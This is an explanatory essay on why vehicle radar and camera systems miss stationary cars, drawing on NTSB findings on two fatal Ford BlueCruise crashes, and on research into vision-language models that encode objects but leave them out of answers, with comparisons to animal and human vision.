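The radar also measures distance by sweeping its frequency up and down or in repeated ramps. An echo from farther away arrives later, so its frequency differs more from the one the radar is sending when it arrives. The radar compares several sweeps to separate the effect of distance from that of speed.

Neither direction nor closing speed distinguishes a stopped car from an overpass 100 m away. If the overpass is 4.5 m above the radar, its direction differs from the car's by only 2.6 degrees. *Making Radar Detections Safe for Autonomous Driving* (Brühl, Ewecker et al.) describes radar as strong at measuring distance and speed, moderate at measuring direction and weak at classifying objects. The overpass's height also lowers its closing speed by 0.03 metres per second, but this is too small to measure reliably,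 since the paper puts the accuracy of modern car radars at about 0.05 metres per second.

Radar detects stationary objects. Some systems use their echoes to map the free space around a car. Others assume that most echoes come from stationary objects and use them to calculate the car's own speed. Brühl and colleagues describe a method for locating a car on a map that deletes the moving vehicles and keeps the rest. If a braking system ignores a parked car, the cause may therefore be how the software processes the echo.

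### Removing the background

*Dynamic Clutter Removal*, a 2024 design guide from the chipmaker Texas Instruments, shows how software can discard stationary objects. From a moving car, a stationary object at angle θ has a speed along the line of sight of

V(θ) = Vₛ cos(θ + α),

where Vₛ is the speed of the sensor and α is the angle at which it is mounted. For a forward-facing radar at 72 mph, α is 0, and a sign 20 degrees to the side approaches at 32.2 × cos 20° = 30.3 metres per second. All stationary objects fall on the same curve. The software estimates Vₛ and α from echoes off the nearby road surface, deletes every point close to the curve and passes the remaining points to the program that tracks vehicles.

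A car's radar measures how fast each object is approaching or receding. For stationary objects, that speed depends only on the car's own motion and the object's direction, so plotting speed against direction puts them all on one predictable curve. A parked car falls on this curve along with the guardrail beside it, and in systems that discard these detections as clutter, the tracker never receives either one. The convexity detectors in a frog's retina have a similar limitation, since they don't respond to an object that moves together with its background.

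Clutter removal is an optional feature of a demonstration system for a rear-mounted radar that monitors the driver's blind spot, where a parked car poses little danger. The guide shows that deleting stationary objects is easy, but not that any carmaker does so in the radar that controls a car's brakes. A forward radar can instead keep the points from stationary objects and give them less weight.

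### Why designers discount stationary objects

Stopped vehicles are rare compared with the harmless objects that produce similar echoes. Suppose, for illustration, that for every stopped vehicle in the car's lane, a radar picks up 10,000 harmless stationary objects that seem to lie straight ahead, and that the software flags 99% of the stopped vehicles and only 1% of the harmless objects. It would then flag about 100 harmless objects for each stopped vehicle, so about 99% of its emergency stops would be mistakes.

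Requiring a camera to confirm radar detections would reduce false alarms. If the camera wrongly confirms 1% of the radar's false alarms, only one remains for each stopped vehicle. But the system would then miss every stopped vehicle that the camera doesn't recognise. If the camera recognises 90% by day and 50% at night, and its errors are independent of the radar's, the combined system will detect 89% by day and about 50% at night. Moving vehicles cause less difficulty because bridges and signs are stationary, so a radar echo from a moving object is stronger evidence of a vehicle.

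The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes a real choice of this kind in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). Ford's adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and slows down behind slower traffic, but Ford designed it not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. Ford defines a vehicle as stationary if the sensors have never registered it as moving, so a car that they tracked before it stopped does not count. The same distinction applies to a frog, for which a fly that lands in front of it differs from one that was there all along.

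Ford told the NTSB that it was concerned about its system mistaking signs, overpasses and bridge supports for vehicles, and about the effect of sudden braking on the traffic behind. At higher speeds a car has to react to objects further away, and its sensors are more likely to select the wrong object at that distance. Ford believes its approach is consistent with that of the rest of the industry.

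Automatic emergency braking is a separate system. In the Ford model that the NTSB investigated, it can respond to stationary vehicles at any speed above 3 mph, according to the owner's manual, but only when it detects them with high confidence from the combined camera and radar data. The collision warning needs less evidence, and radar alone can trigger it if the object is moving.

BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering. The driver must supervise it constantly but may let go of the wheel on some motorways at up to 80 mph. Above 65 mph, the cruise control does not slow the car for a vehicle that has been stationary since the system detected it, so the car depends on emergency braking or the driver. The owner's manual did not mention this limit.

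### The two BlueCruise crashes

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using hands-free BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda CR-V in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. The impact, at 74.7 mph, killed the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver had been following directions on the central screen to a charging station. According to the eye-tracking data, he looked at the road for at most 0.4 of the last five seconds before the crash, although the NTSB elsewhere gives about one second.

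Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at about 72 mph through roadworks in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had apparently broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius, killing the drivers of the Elantra and the Prius. The NTSB estimated the Mach-E driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment. An in-car camera had photographed her holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel.

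Emergency braking was switched on in both cars, but neither system requested it. Neither driver braked or steered away.

### What the Philadelphia car recorded

The car in Philadelphia saved five readings per second for the two seconds before impact. The readings come from software that combines camera and radar data to describe the lead vehicle, the one it classifies as ahead in the same lane. The software also assigns a confidence score from 0 to 5, and emergency braking requires a 5.

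| Seconds before impact | Lead vehicle recorded | Position | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Moving | 71 m ahead, 4.65 m to the right | 0 |
| 1.8 | Moving | 71 m ahead, 5.05 m to the right | 0 |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | None | None | 0 |
| 0.4 | Stationary | 15 m ahead, 0.45 m to the left | 0 |
| 0.2 | Stationary | 8 m ahead, 0.75 m to the left | 0 |
| 0 | Stationary | At the point of impact | 0 |

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved round the stopped cars. The stationary vehicle's position matches that of the Elantra. The forward camera system recorded no threat throughout. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but the data don't show whether the driver received it.

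The NTSB concludes that radar most likely produced the detection at 0.4 seconds, and that the system may have required more than a radar signal to trigger emergency braking. That would be a failure at the third stage, the decision rule. The software had correctly labelled the car stationary, but the label did not trigger braking.

By then, however, the decision hardly mattered. Braking 0.4 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed by only 4 or 5 mph, assuming the brakes take 0.2 seconds to build up and then slow the car at 1 g, as in a strong emergency stop. To stop in time, the car had to start braking about 60 m from the Elantra, nearly two seconds before impact. The more important failure is that the software listed no stationary vehicle during most of those two seconds.

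The camera captured the Elantra one second before impact, about 30 m away, with what looks like a person standing beside it, but the combined data from that moment list no vehicle. The loss therefore happened after the camera sensor, though the log doesn't show whether the image-processing software failed to encode the Elantra or encoded it and then rejected it. The radar may also have received a much earlier echo that the software discounted. The car tracks several objects at once but saves data only on the lead vehicle, so the system may still have represented the Elantra when the log listed no vehicle.

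The Elantra's confidence rating of 0 is also hard to interpret. The software gave the moving Genesis the same rating, so the zero does not show that the software had lower confidence in stationary objects.

### What else could explain the crashes

Several conditions made detection difficult in Philadelphia. The Elantra stood between two street lights with little direct light on it, partly to the left of its lane on a right-hand bend. The Ford was traveling 27 mph over the speed limit. The Genesis may have hidden the stopped cars until it swerved, though the data don't go back far enough to show when it did. Two seconds before impact, it was recorded in the next lane and slightly beyond the Elantra, so it should no longer have blocked the view. It could still have delayed detection if the software needed time to confirm a newly visible object.

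Some of these difficulties were absent in the San Antonio crash. Street lights lit all the lanes, the road was straight, and the Honda was visible from about 1,300 feet (400 m) away, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A car ahead had changed lanes to avoid the Honda, but the NTSB concluded from the witness's account that the Ford wasn't directly behind that car, so a suddenly revealed obstacle doesn't explain the crash.

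The San Antonio car saved none of the sensor readings that would show what its software detected. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power might have prevented the recording. Data from other units in the car confirm that the system never requested emergency braking, but they don't show whether the radar or camera had registered the Honda. As a result, less evidence about detection is available for the crash with fewer complications. When it announced its findings, the NTSB (2026) said that no federal rule requires partial automation systems to record data during crashes, and called for one.

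The drivers' inattention explains why they didn't intervene, but it doesn't explain why the automatic systems failed to respond. Both failures were necessary for the cars to hit the stopped vehicles at nearly full speed. In its probable causes, the NTSB put the drivers first:

- In San Antonio, the driver failed to respond because he was distracted, probably by the navigation display, and relied too much on the automation. The inability of the Ford's systems to detect and respond to the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position, which may have resulted from its driver's drunkenness.
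- In Philadelphia, the driver failed to respond because of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably by her phone. She too had relied too much on the automation. Her speed contributed, as did Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting system properly with BlueCruise.

Ford's representatives said they would not expect the current generation of emergency braking, which combines radar and camera data, to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake under such conditions. They cited high speed, darkness and the movements of nearby vehicles. The NTSB agreed that both crashes were probably beyond what the systems could handle. A malfunction is therefore a less likely explanation, but drivers could encounter the same weakness in a car that is working as designed.

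### Parked emergency vehicles

Police cars and fire engines often stop in traffic lanes with their lights flashing, and they present the same problem as other stationary vehicles. In August 2021, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after a series of crashes at emergency scenes. Autopilot, like BlueCruise, steers and controls speed while the driver supervises.

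By June 2022, the agency had examined 16 crashes into emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. In most of them, the Tesla gave a collision warning immediately before impact, and emergency braking intervened in about half. Where video was available, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds. Many of the cars therefore detected an obstacle, but too late to avoid it.

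NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, after Tesla had recalled about two million cars to strengthen its checks on driver attention. The agency focused on whether drivers stayed engaged, so its findings don't establish why the cars reacted late. In an earlier investigation of a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected the driver's hand on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

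*PaniCar* (Feldman et al., 2025) found that flashing emergency lights in the dark could make an object detector's confidence in a car rise and fall with the flashes. At the low points, it could drop below the threshold for reporting the car. A system that needs to recognise an object in several successive frames might then react late. The study did not test Autopilot, so it shows only a possible cause of the Tesla crashes.

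The stopped cars in both BlueCruise crashes may also have had their hazard lights flashing. Police found the Honda's hazard lights still flashing, and a passing driver in Philadelphia remembered seeing them on a stopped sedan. The car using BlueCruise in Philadelphia saved only one small image per second, which is too little data to test whether flashing affected its camera system.

### Tests at lower speeds

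The 2022 Mach-E had performed well in tests with a stopped car ahead, but the crashes happened at much higher speeds. The table compares the tests with the crashes, and its last column gives the distance needed to stop on a dry, level road under the same braking assumptions as above.

| Test or crash | Speed | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| US government and IIHS tests of emergency braking | 25 mph | 9 m |
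| US government test of collision warning | 45 mph | 25 m |
| European safety-rating test (Euro NCAP) | 50 mph | 30 m |
| Philadelphia crash | 72 mph | 60 m |
| San Antonio crash | 75 mph | 64 m |

To avoid the Philadelphia crash by braking alone, the car had to recognise the Elantra from nearly seven times the distance required in the 25 mph test. At that distance, the Elantra would take up less of the camera's image. A good result at 25 mph is therefore weak evidence of how the same system will perform on a motorway.

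The NTSB concluded that at the posted limit of 45 mph, the Philadelphia car would have been more likely to warn its driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash. The test results support this, though the tests didn't reproduce the bend, the darkness and the swerving car.

Testing organisations have since raised their test speeds. In April 2025, the IIHS published a new emergency-braking test with speeds of up to 43 mph. Euro NCAP's October 2025 protocol tests adaptive cruise control as it approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 130 km/h (81 mph), which covers the speeds of both crashes. The US government's rating programme and the IIHS do not evaluate adaptive cruise control.

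### The US braking standard

In May 2024, NHTSA issued FMVSS 127, a standard that requires automatic emergency braking on all new light vehicles. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at speeds up to 62 mph, and pedestrians at up to 45 mph. The requirements apply by day and at night with low-beam headlights.

Between 62 and 90 mph, the system must brake for a vehicle ahead, but the standard doesn't specify how much it must reduce the impact speed. A car could therefore comply by braking too late to make much difference. But the NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stationary vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. It cites crash data in which this reduction in speed lowers the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

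NHTSA made minor changes to the standard in November 2024, including a correction to a pedestrian test, but left the main requirements in place (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, *Federal Register*, 2024).

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed postponing the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, and giving small manufacturers until September 2032. The 2029 deadline remains in force unless NHTSA adopts the change, as Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a law firm's commentary from earlier in the year, explains. Some headlines, including FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, describe the extension as already made, but the FenderBender article refers to a notice of proposed rulemaking. A court challenge to the standard is on hold.

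NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking deadline by two years because "the technology has not progressed as much as expected", according to Land Line's *NHTSA* article. The agency was uncertain whether carmakers could comply by 2029, and feared that cars that didn't comply could not legally be sold. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that in preliminary government tests of 2025 models, emergency braking still had trouble at high speeds and in low light. Both BlueCruise crashes happened at high speed and in low light, and low light was also a factor when some cars failed to brake for mannequins in reflective clothing.

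Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary. In a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), the group found the proposal especially puzzling because the government was also speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which use automatic braking too. The test results support NHTSA's claim that the requirements are difficult to meet, but they don't show that carmakers need two more years. They also suggest that the weakness exposed by the BlueCruise crashes will remain in some new cars for longer if the agency adopts the delay.

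### Braking for nothing

A system that brakes more readily for stationary objects will also brake more often when the road is clear, an error drivers call phantom braking. The danger is greatest for the vehicles behind, whose drivers have no reason to expect it.

Lorry drivers' complaints in Land Line, a US trucking magazine, suggest that false braking is a real problem. They describe braking set off by the shadow of an overpass or by a guardrail on a bend. A guardrail on a bend lies straight ahead of the vehicle before the road turns, so a radar can easily mistake it for an obstacle. A shadow can't reflect radio waves, so in those cases either a camera misread the shadow or the radar responded to the overpass itself.

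In May 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner lorries after 18 complaints that they braked automatically when there was no obstacle. Some came to a complete stop in a traffic lane. The investigation was still open in late 2026. Complaints like these show that phantom braking happens, but not how often, because drivers don't report every case and the number of kilometres driven without a false stop is unknown. The lorries' systems may also differ from those in cars.

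Without rates for both missed obstacles and false stops, outsiders can't judge whether Ford set its confidence requirement too high. A lower requirement might have made the Philadelphia car brake, but only if the software had selected the Elantra earlier, and the same setting might have caused false stops elsewhere. Frequent false stops can also lead to missed obstacles indirectly, by giving annoyed drivers a reason to turn emergency braking off. In the Mach-E, a driver could turn it off until the next start, even while using BlueCruise.

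## When a model encodes an object but does not report it

The Philadelphia car's log listed no vehicle for most of the last two seconds, but this doesn't show whether its software had registered the stopped Elantra. Similarly, if a vision-language model describes a street without mentioning a cyclist, its encoder may have dropped the cyclist, its language component may have misread the encoding, or the question may have been only about the shop signs.

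Each cause has a different remedy: a better encoder, better use of its output, or a different instruction. Researchers tell the causes apart by comparing the encoder's output for pairs of images, training classifiers to detect the missing detail in the model's internal activations, and asking the model about the object directly.

In most of these models, a small network converts the encoder's output for each image patch into visual tokens, which have the same format as the language model's encoded words. The language model processes the visual tokens and then the question before writing its answer.

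### Image pairs that an encoder confuses

Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, looked for pairs of photographs that look clearly different to a person but that CLIP, the encoder in most open vision-language models of the time, encodes in nearly the same way. They compared encodings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They kept pairs that scored above 0.95 with CLIP but below 0.6 with another encoder, DINOv2. For 150 such pairs, they wrote simple questions, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both images, so guessing would score 25%.

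People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Most models scored below 25%. GPT-4V did better but was still more than 50 percentage points behind people.

Low scores on these pairs are weak evidence of how CLIP performs on ordinary photographs, because the researchers chose the pairs for CLIP's failures. They sorted the details into nine kinds, including orientation, number and viewpoint, and tested ten versions of CLIP and similar encoders. Larger networks and more training data helped with only two kinds, colour and the state of an object. Across the nine kinds, the scores of two vision-language models built on CLIP correlated with CLIP's own at more than 0.7. Adding DINOv2's output also improved the answers of one such model, which suggests that the encoder was part of the problem.

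Yet two encodings with a similarity of 0.95 may preserve the detail that distinguishes the images. If the encodings are equally long, they differ by √(2 − 2 × 0.95) = 0.32 times that length, and a later stage might be able to use that difference. The comparison also uses one summary encoding per image, whereas the language model receives an encoding of each patch. Comparing paired images can therefore provide evidence of a weak encoder, but it can't prove that the detail never reached the language model.

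### Reading a model's activations

A more direct test uses a probe, a small classifier that predicts a detail of the image from the model's activations. Researchers leave the model unchanged, record its activations for many images where that detail is known, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If the probe does well, the activations contain the detail.

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, applied probes to failures on surprisingly basic visual tasks. They asked models about simple drawings, such as whether two circles overlap or which letter of a word is circled. Four leading models averaged 58.07% over seven tasks, compared with 24% for guessing. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 77.84%. The four models counted overlapping circles correctly only 39% of the time overall, although they counted separate circles well.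 Two models that reason at length before answering did no better.

Probes on the encoders of two small open models identified whether circles overlapped and how often two lines crossed with at least 99.47% accuracy, so those encoders were not blind, despite the paper's title. The models therefore lost the information after encoding, as LLaVA-Video did when it encoded the direction of a moving shape but gave the wrong answer. But the probes covered only two of the seven tasks and none of the four commercial models, whose activations outsiders can't record.

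A high probe score can also mislead, because the probe may learn the task itself instead of reading an answer the model already encodes. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) guards against this by training a second probe on randomly shuffled labels. If that probe also does well, it has enough capacity to memorise, and the first probe's score is weak evidence that the model encodes the answer. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained probes to find points on a chart and tested them on combinations of horizontal and vertical position absent from the probes' training data.

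A low probe score is ambiguous too. Many probes receive the average of all the patch encodings, and *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) warns that averaging can hide what the separate patches contain. Suppose a red patch is encoded as (1, 0) and a blue one as (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5) whether red is on the left or the right, so a probe on the average can't recover red's position, even though the order of the patch encodings shows it.

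### How often the evidence goes unused

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) used probes to estimate what share of errors happen after encoding. They asked two open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 crowded photographs.

Their probe uses the language model's own vocabulary. For a yellow car, it takes the visual tokens that cover the car and calculates which words each token supports most strongly. It then measures how many rival colour words rank below "yellow" and combines the results from every layer. A second probe checks whether the model has located the car. If both probes succeed on a question the model got wrong, the researchers count the error as unused evidence.

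By this measure, unused evidence accounted for 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because a probe can report evidence that isn't there, the researchers also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object and recorded how often the probe then found nothing. If it finds nothing at least as often when evidence is truly missing, the share of errors with unused evidence is at least

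1 − (share with no evidence found) / (share with no evidence found after adding noise).

For LLaVA, the probe found nothing in 15.6% of errors, and the published bound implies that this rate is about 69% after adding noise. These rates give a bound of 1 − 0.156/0.69, or roughly 77%. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

The assumption behind the bound could fail for objects with a typical colour. The tokens covering a banana might support "yellow" just because the model recognised a banana, and noise that hides the banana would remove that false evidence too. The probe would then find no colour more often with noise than when only the colour is missing, so the bound would be too high.

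A further experiment supports the diagnosis without relying on the bound. The researchers increased the weight that the language model gave to the part of the image containing the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the other errors. The difference is in the expected direction, but about three quarters of the errors attributed to unused evidence remained.

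These figures apply to two fairly small models and to simple properties of visible objects. An encoder can lose other details much more often, possibly including shapes that only motion reveals.

### Failing to see or failing to know

Some questions need knowledge as well as sight. A model that gives the wrong native region for a moth may have mistaken the species, or it may have identified the moth and not known where it lives. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, separated such cases by asking further questions. They tested four open models on 4,863 questions about famous people, landmarks, logos and paintings, and 2,116 about plants and animals. For each question, they:

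1. asked whether the picture showed the correct entity, and repeated the question with three wrong names of the same general type. The model passed if it said yes to the right name and no to the others;
2. asked the original question if the model had passed;
3. asked it again with the name included if the answer was wrong, such as "What year was Tom Cruise born?" instead of "What year was this actor born?"

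They classed a fact as one that the model couldn't recall from the picture if naming the entity corrected the answer, and as unknown if it didn't.

No model correctly answered more than 34.9% of the questions about famous entities or 20.8% of those about species. Models failed to recognise the entity in 6% to 26% of all cases, depending on the model and dataset. Unknown facts were more common, at 37% to 38% for famous entities and 51% to 64% for species. In another 13% to 21% of cases, the model answered correctly only when the question included the entity's name.

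The recognition check may be too easy, and the researchers acknowledge that a model can pass it by identifying the entity only coarsely. For example, a model that can tell a moth from a beetle could reject a beetle's name without recognizing which moth is shown. Some of the facts counted as unknown could therefore reflect failures of recognition.

They then tried to predict the type of failure from the model's activations before it began to answer. They also added pictures blurred or otherwise degraded until the model no longer recognised the entity. The table gives the best average score for each prediction. The score summarises how precise the probe stays as it picks out more of the relevant cases. A perfect probe would score 100, while the score for guessing depends on how common those cases are.

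| What the probe had to predict | Best probe | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises the entity | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Whether a failure came from a degraded picture or an unknown entity | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Whether the model answers correctly after recognising the entity | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Whether naming the entity would fix a wrong answer | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The probe could have scored 97.0 by detecting poor image quality, because all the degraded pictures were blurred, noisy, compressed or shrunk, and the pictures of unknown entities were not. The result in the last row is barely better than guessing. The activations therefore help predict whether a model will fail, but they are of little use in determining whether it lacks a fact or just can't recall it from a picture.

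Choosing a remedy based on the predicted failure raised accuracy by 31 to 39 percentage points. But GPT-5 carried out the remedies, often by supplying the name or the missing fact, so much of the gain came from a stronger model's knowledge.

### Leaving out what the task doesn't ask for

A model can also recognise an object but leave it out of its report because the instruction was about something else. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, measured this by giving models the same material with a narrow instruction and with an open one. The study counted an omission only if the model had reported the item under the open instruction.

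The first experiment used 64 written descriptions of scans, each mentioning a lung nodule and a life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four models received instructions either to work up the nodule in detail or to report all significant findings. When asked for all significant findings, they mentioned the dangerous one almost every time.

The second experiment tested vision. Shin pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto 12 chest images, on the left or the right, to make 48 pictures. The models had to count pairs of ribs or describe everything they saw. When asked to describe everything, they reported the star in 79% to 96% of pictures.

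| Model | Mentioned the dangerous finding while assessing the nodule | Mentioned the star while counting ribs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 50% |

The models generally followed the narrow instruction. In 69% to 75% of the written cases, the two GPT models completed the nodule work-up and left out the dangerous finding. Asking for more detail sometimes helped. When asked a single question about the nodule, the models gave short answers and almost never mentioned the other finding, but when asked three questions, Claude Haiku mentioned it 88% of the time.

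A smaller version of the written test included three larger models. GPT-5 never mentioned the finding under a narrow instruction, but many of its responses were empty, leaving only nine usable comparisons for the ordinary work-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it at most 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases, and in 96% even when the instruction explicitly forbade mentioning it.

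The dangerous findings were all in text, and the objects in the pictures were harmless, so the results don't establish how often a model would omit a real tumour that it could see. The open instruction for the pictures also told models to include anything unexpected or artificial, which is nearly the same as asking them to report a pasted star. Under that instruction, GPT-4o reported artificial objects in 36% of the pictures that had none, so some of its apparent detections may have been lucky guesses. Still, all four models distinguished pictures with an added object from those without one better than chance.

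The order of the image and the question is a clue to where the star was lost. When the image comes first, as in the models that Veikherman and colleagues studied, the question can't change the visual tokens, so the star would have the same encoding whether the model was counting ribs or describing the picture. But *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a task description placed before the image does change the visual tokens. Probes could then identify which objects the task referred to, but did no better than chance without the description. An instruction can therefore affect the encoding as well as the report if it comes before the image.

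A model's explanations of its answers aren't a reliable substitute for asking it directly what it sees. In *Beyond What They Say* (2026), a version of Qwen2.5 received polygon puzzles with one misleading hint in the text and another in the image. In 35 of the 49 resulting errors, its explanation mentioned only the text hint. The paper notes that this doesn't show whether the model missed the visual hint or merely didn't report it, because nobody asked the model to identify that hint.

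A second model can catch some of these omissions. For 24 of the written cases, Shin gave Claude Sonnet the original description and GPT-4o mini's report, which in every case omitted the dangerous finding. Claude Sonnet restored all 24 findings and raised three false alerts on 24 cases that had no dangerous finding. A second model would help less with an image if its encoder also dropped the object.

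### The gorilla on the scan

People who concentrate on one task can miss an obvious object, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In a 1999 experiment by Simons and Chabris, people counted basketball passes in a video while someone in a gorilla suit walked through the scene, and roughly half didn't notice. Drew and colleagues tested experts in 2013 by placing a gorilla the size of a matchbook in a chest scan. Shin writes that 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules did not report the gorilla, and that many of them had looked straight at it.

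The rib-counting test resembles these experiments in design. In both, an instruction makes part of the scene relevant, and the viewer leaves out an object that it could report under another instruction. Good performance on the assigned task is no evidence that the viewer would mention anything else.

People and models may omit an object for different reasons. Observers who miss the gorilla typically deny having seen it when asked afterwards. The usual explanation is that attention is limited and the counting task uses most of it. A language model does not have this human limit, and it may leave out the star only because it was instructed to count ribs. Shin therefore claims a similarity in behaviour, not in mechanism.

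Asking the model afterwards would make the test closer to the human one, but not equivalent to it. The model can process the picture again with the new question in mind, whereas a person has to rely on memory once the video has ended. As with a missed tumour, neither a radiologist's eye movements nor a later denial shows how much of the gorilla the brain encoded.

The rates are hard to compare for the same reason. The models omitted the star in 46% to 100% of the rib-counting tests, a range that includes both human figures, but the human experiments measured what people noticed, while the model tests measured what the models mentioned.

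### How well current models do

The models that failed on dogs' orientations and overlapping circles date from 2023 and 2024. Two 2026 studies of newer models reach seemingly opposite conclusions.

Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, compared nine models released between 2017 and 2025. Each model described 100 everyday photographs and 100 film scenes with complicated social behaviour, using one sentence per image. The researchers measured how close each description was in meaning to the one people had voted best. The four older models' descriptions were no better than the worst human ones. Those from the five newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, came close to the best human ones, and did so again on 100 pictures that had never been online.

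When a newer model left out an object that the best human description mentioned, the researchers asked about it by location. For example, they might ask whether a person next to a wall was holding anything, and then what it was. This separated objects the model couldn't detect from those it misnamed and those it could name but had left out. All three errors had become rare. But the test covers only what a person would put in a one-sentence summary, and the researchers prompted models to leave out objects that didn't help explain the scene, so a small hazard in the background could go unmentioned without counting as an error.

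In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap. Their benchmark has 522 questions about images and videos that people can answer from everyday experience, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone stopped running after a bus. People got 93.1% right, while the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 46.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 44.6%.

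To check that the questions require sight, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the questions without the images and videos. Its score fell to 6.6%. It answered only four questions correctly on all three attempts, and most of its successes were on questions with two possible answers.

The two studies are compatible, because naming the main things in a scene is easier than judging how they relate. Guo and colleagues excluded questions that could be answered by seeing one detail more clearly, so 53.6% isn't GPT-6 Astra's object detection rate. Even so, they attributed 53% of the models' failures to misjudging something visible, such as size or the direction a person faces, 41% to missing or misreading cues about what the picture doesn't show directly, and only 5% to faulty reasoning. The largest single cause, at 21%, was overlooking a decisive cue. These labels describe the answers, so they can't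 show whether an encoder lost the cue or the language model didn't use it.

Models scored 5 to 21 percentage points higher on a subset of the questions when they worked as agents that could inspect the images again with software tools. The number of cases in which they overlooked a cue fell from 154 to 110, so the images contained information that the models had failed to use on the first attempt. Some of the agents also did far more reasoning, which may account for part of the gain. The models mistook overlap in the flat picture for alignment in depth about as often as before, in 101 cases compared with 102.

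## How far biological vision is a guide

A frog ignores a motionless fly, and the networks that Shah and colleagues trained ignored a photograph when the digit above it revealed the label. The same explanation seems to cover both. Natural selection keeps visual features that helped an animal's ancestors feed, mate and escape, and training keeps features that lowered the error on past images. Neither process preserves responses to stimuli that were rare at the time or harmless to get wrong, so animals and networks should both have blind spots.

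The premises hold almost automatically for networks, since training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the training images. They are less certain for animals. An animal learns during its life, so its visual system can adapt to things its ancestors never met. Natural selection also depends on how much harm a mistake does. A predator that appears once a year can still shape an animal's vision if missing it is usually fatal. Unless engineers change it, cross-entropy gives a rare photograph of a child in the road no more weight than one of a traffic cone, so training neglects rare stimuli more thoroughly than evolution does.

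The conclusion is also weak, because any system that recognises things ignores some differences. Animals are a useful guide to networks only if the same stimuli mislead both, or if whatever protects animals from being misled would also protect networks.

### Signals that misfire

In 1983, the entomologists Gwynne and Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, which were brown and shiny like the females. Before people threw bottles away, a male that courted anything large, brown and shiny would rarely have gone wrong, so males that made finer distinctions would have gained little. The mistake is a false alarm, but like many misses it results from under-sensitivity, because the males respond to a bottle and a female in the same way.

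Biologists call a stimulus supernormal if it triggers a stronger response than the natural one. Ewert's toads chased black cardboard, and turned towards it more when he made it longer in the direction of movement. Real worms are long too, so the toads may have been well tuned to worms, even though the longer cardboard resembles a supernormal stimulus.

Such cases support the premise that animals can respond wrongly to objects their ancestors never met. They don't show how often this happens, since people tend to record the striking ones. They are also weak evidence about networks, because a rule for finding mates and a rule for telling cats from dogs serve different tasks, and there is no reason to expect them to fail on the same objects.

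### Small changes that sway people

People and image classifiers at least recognise the same kinds of object. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether image changes that fool networks also affect people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They gave ten convolutional networks an extra first layer that blurs the outer parts of the picture, as the retina does. Then they searched for changes that pushed all ten networks towards a chosen wrong class. Each pixel could change by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, which is noticeable but wouldn't make someone with time to look mistake a dog for a cat.

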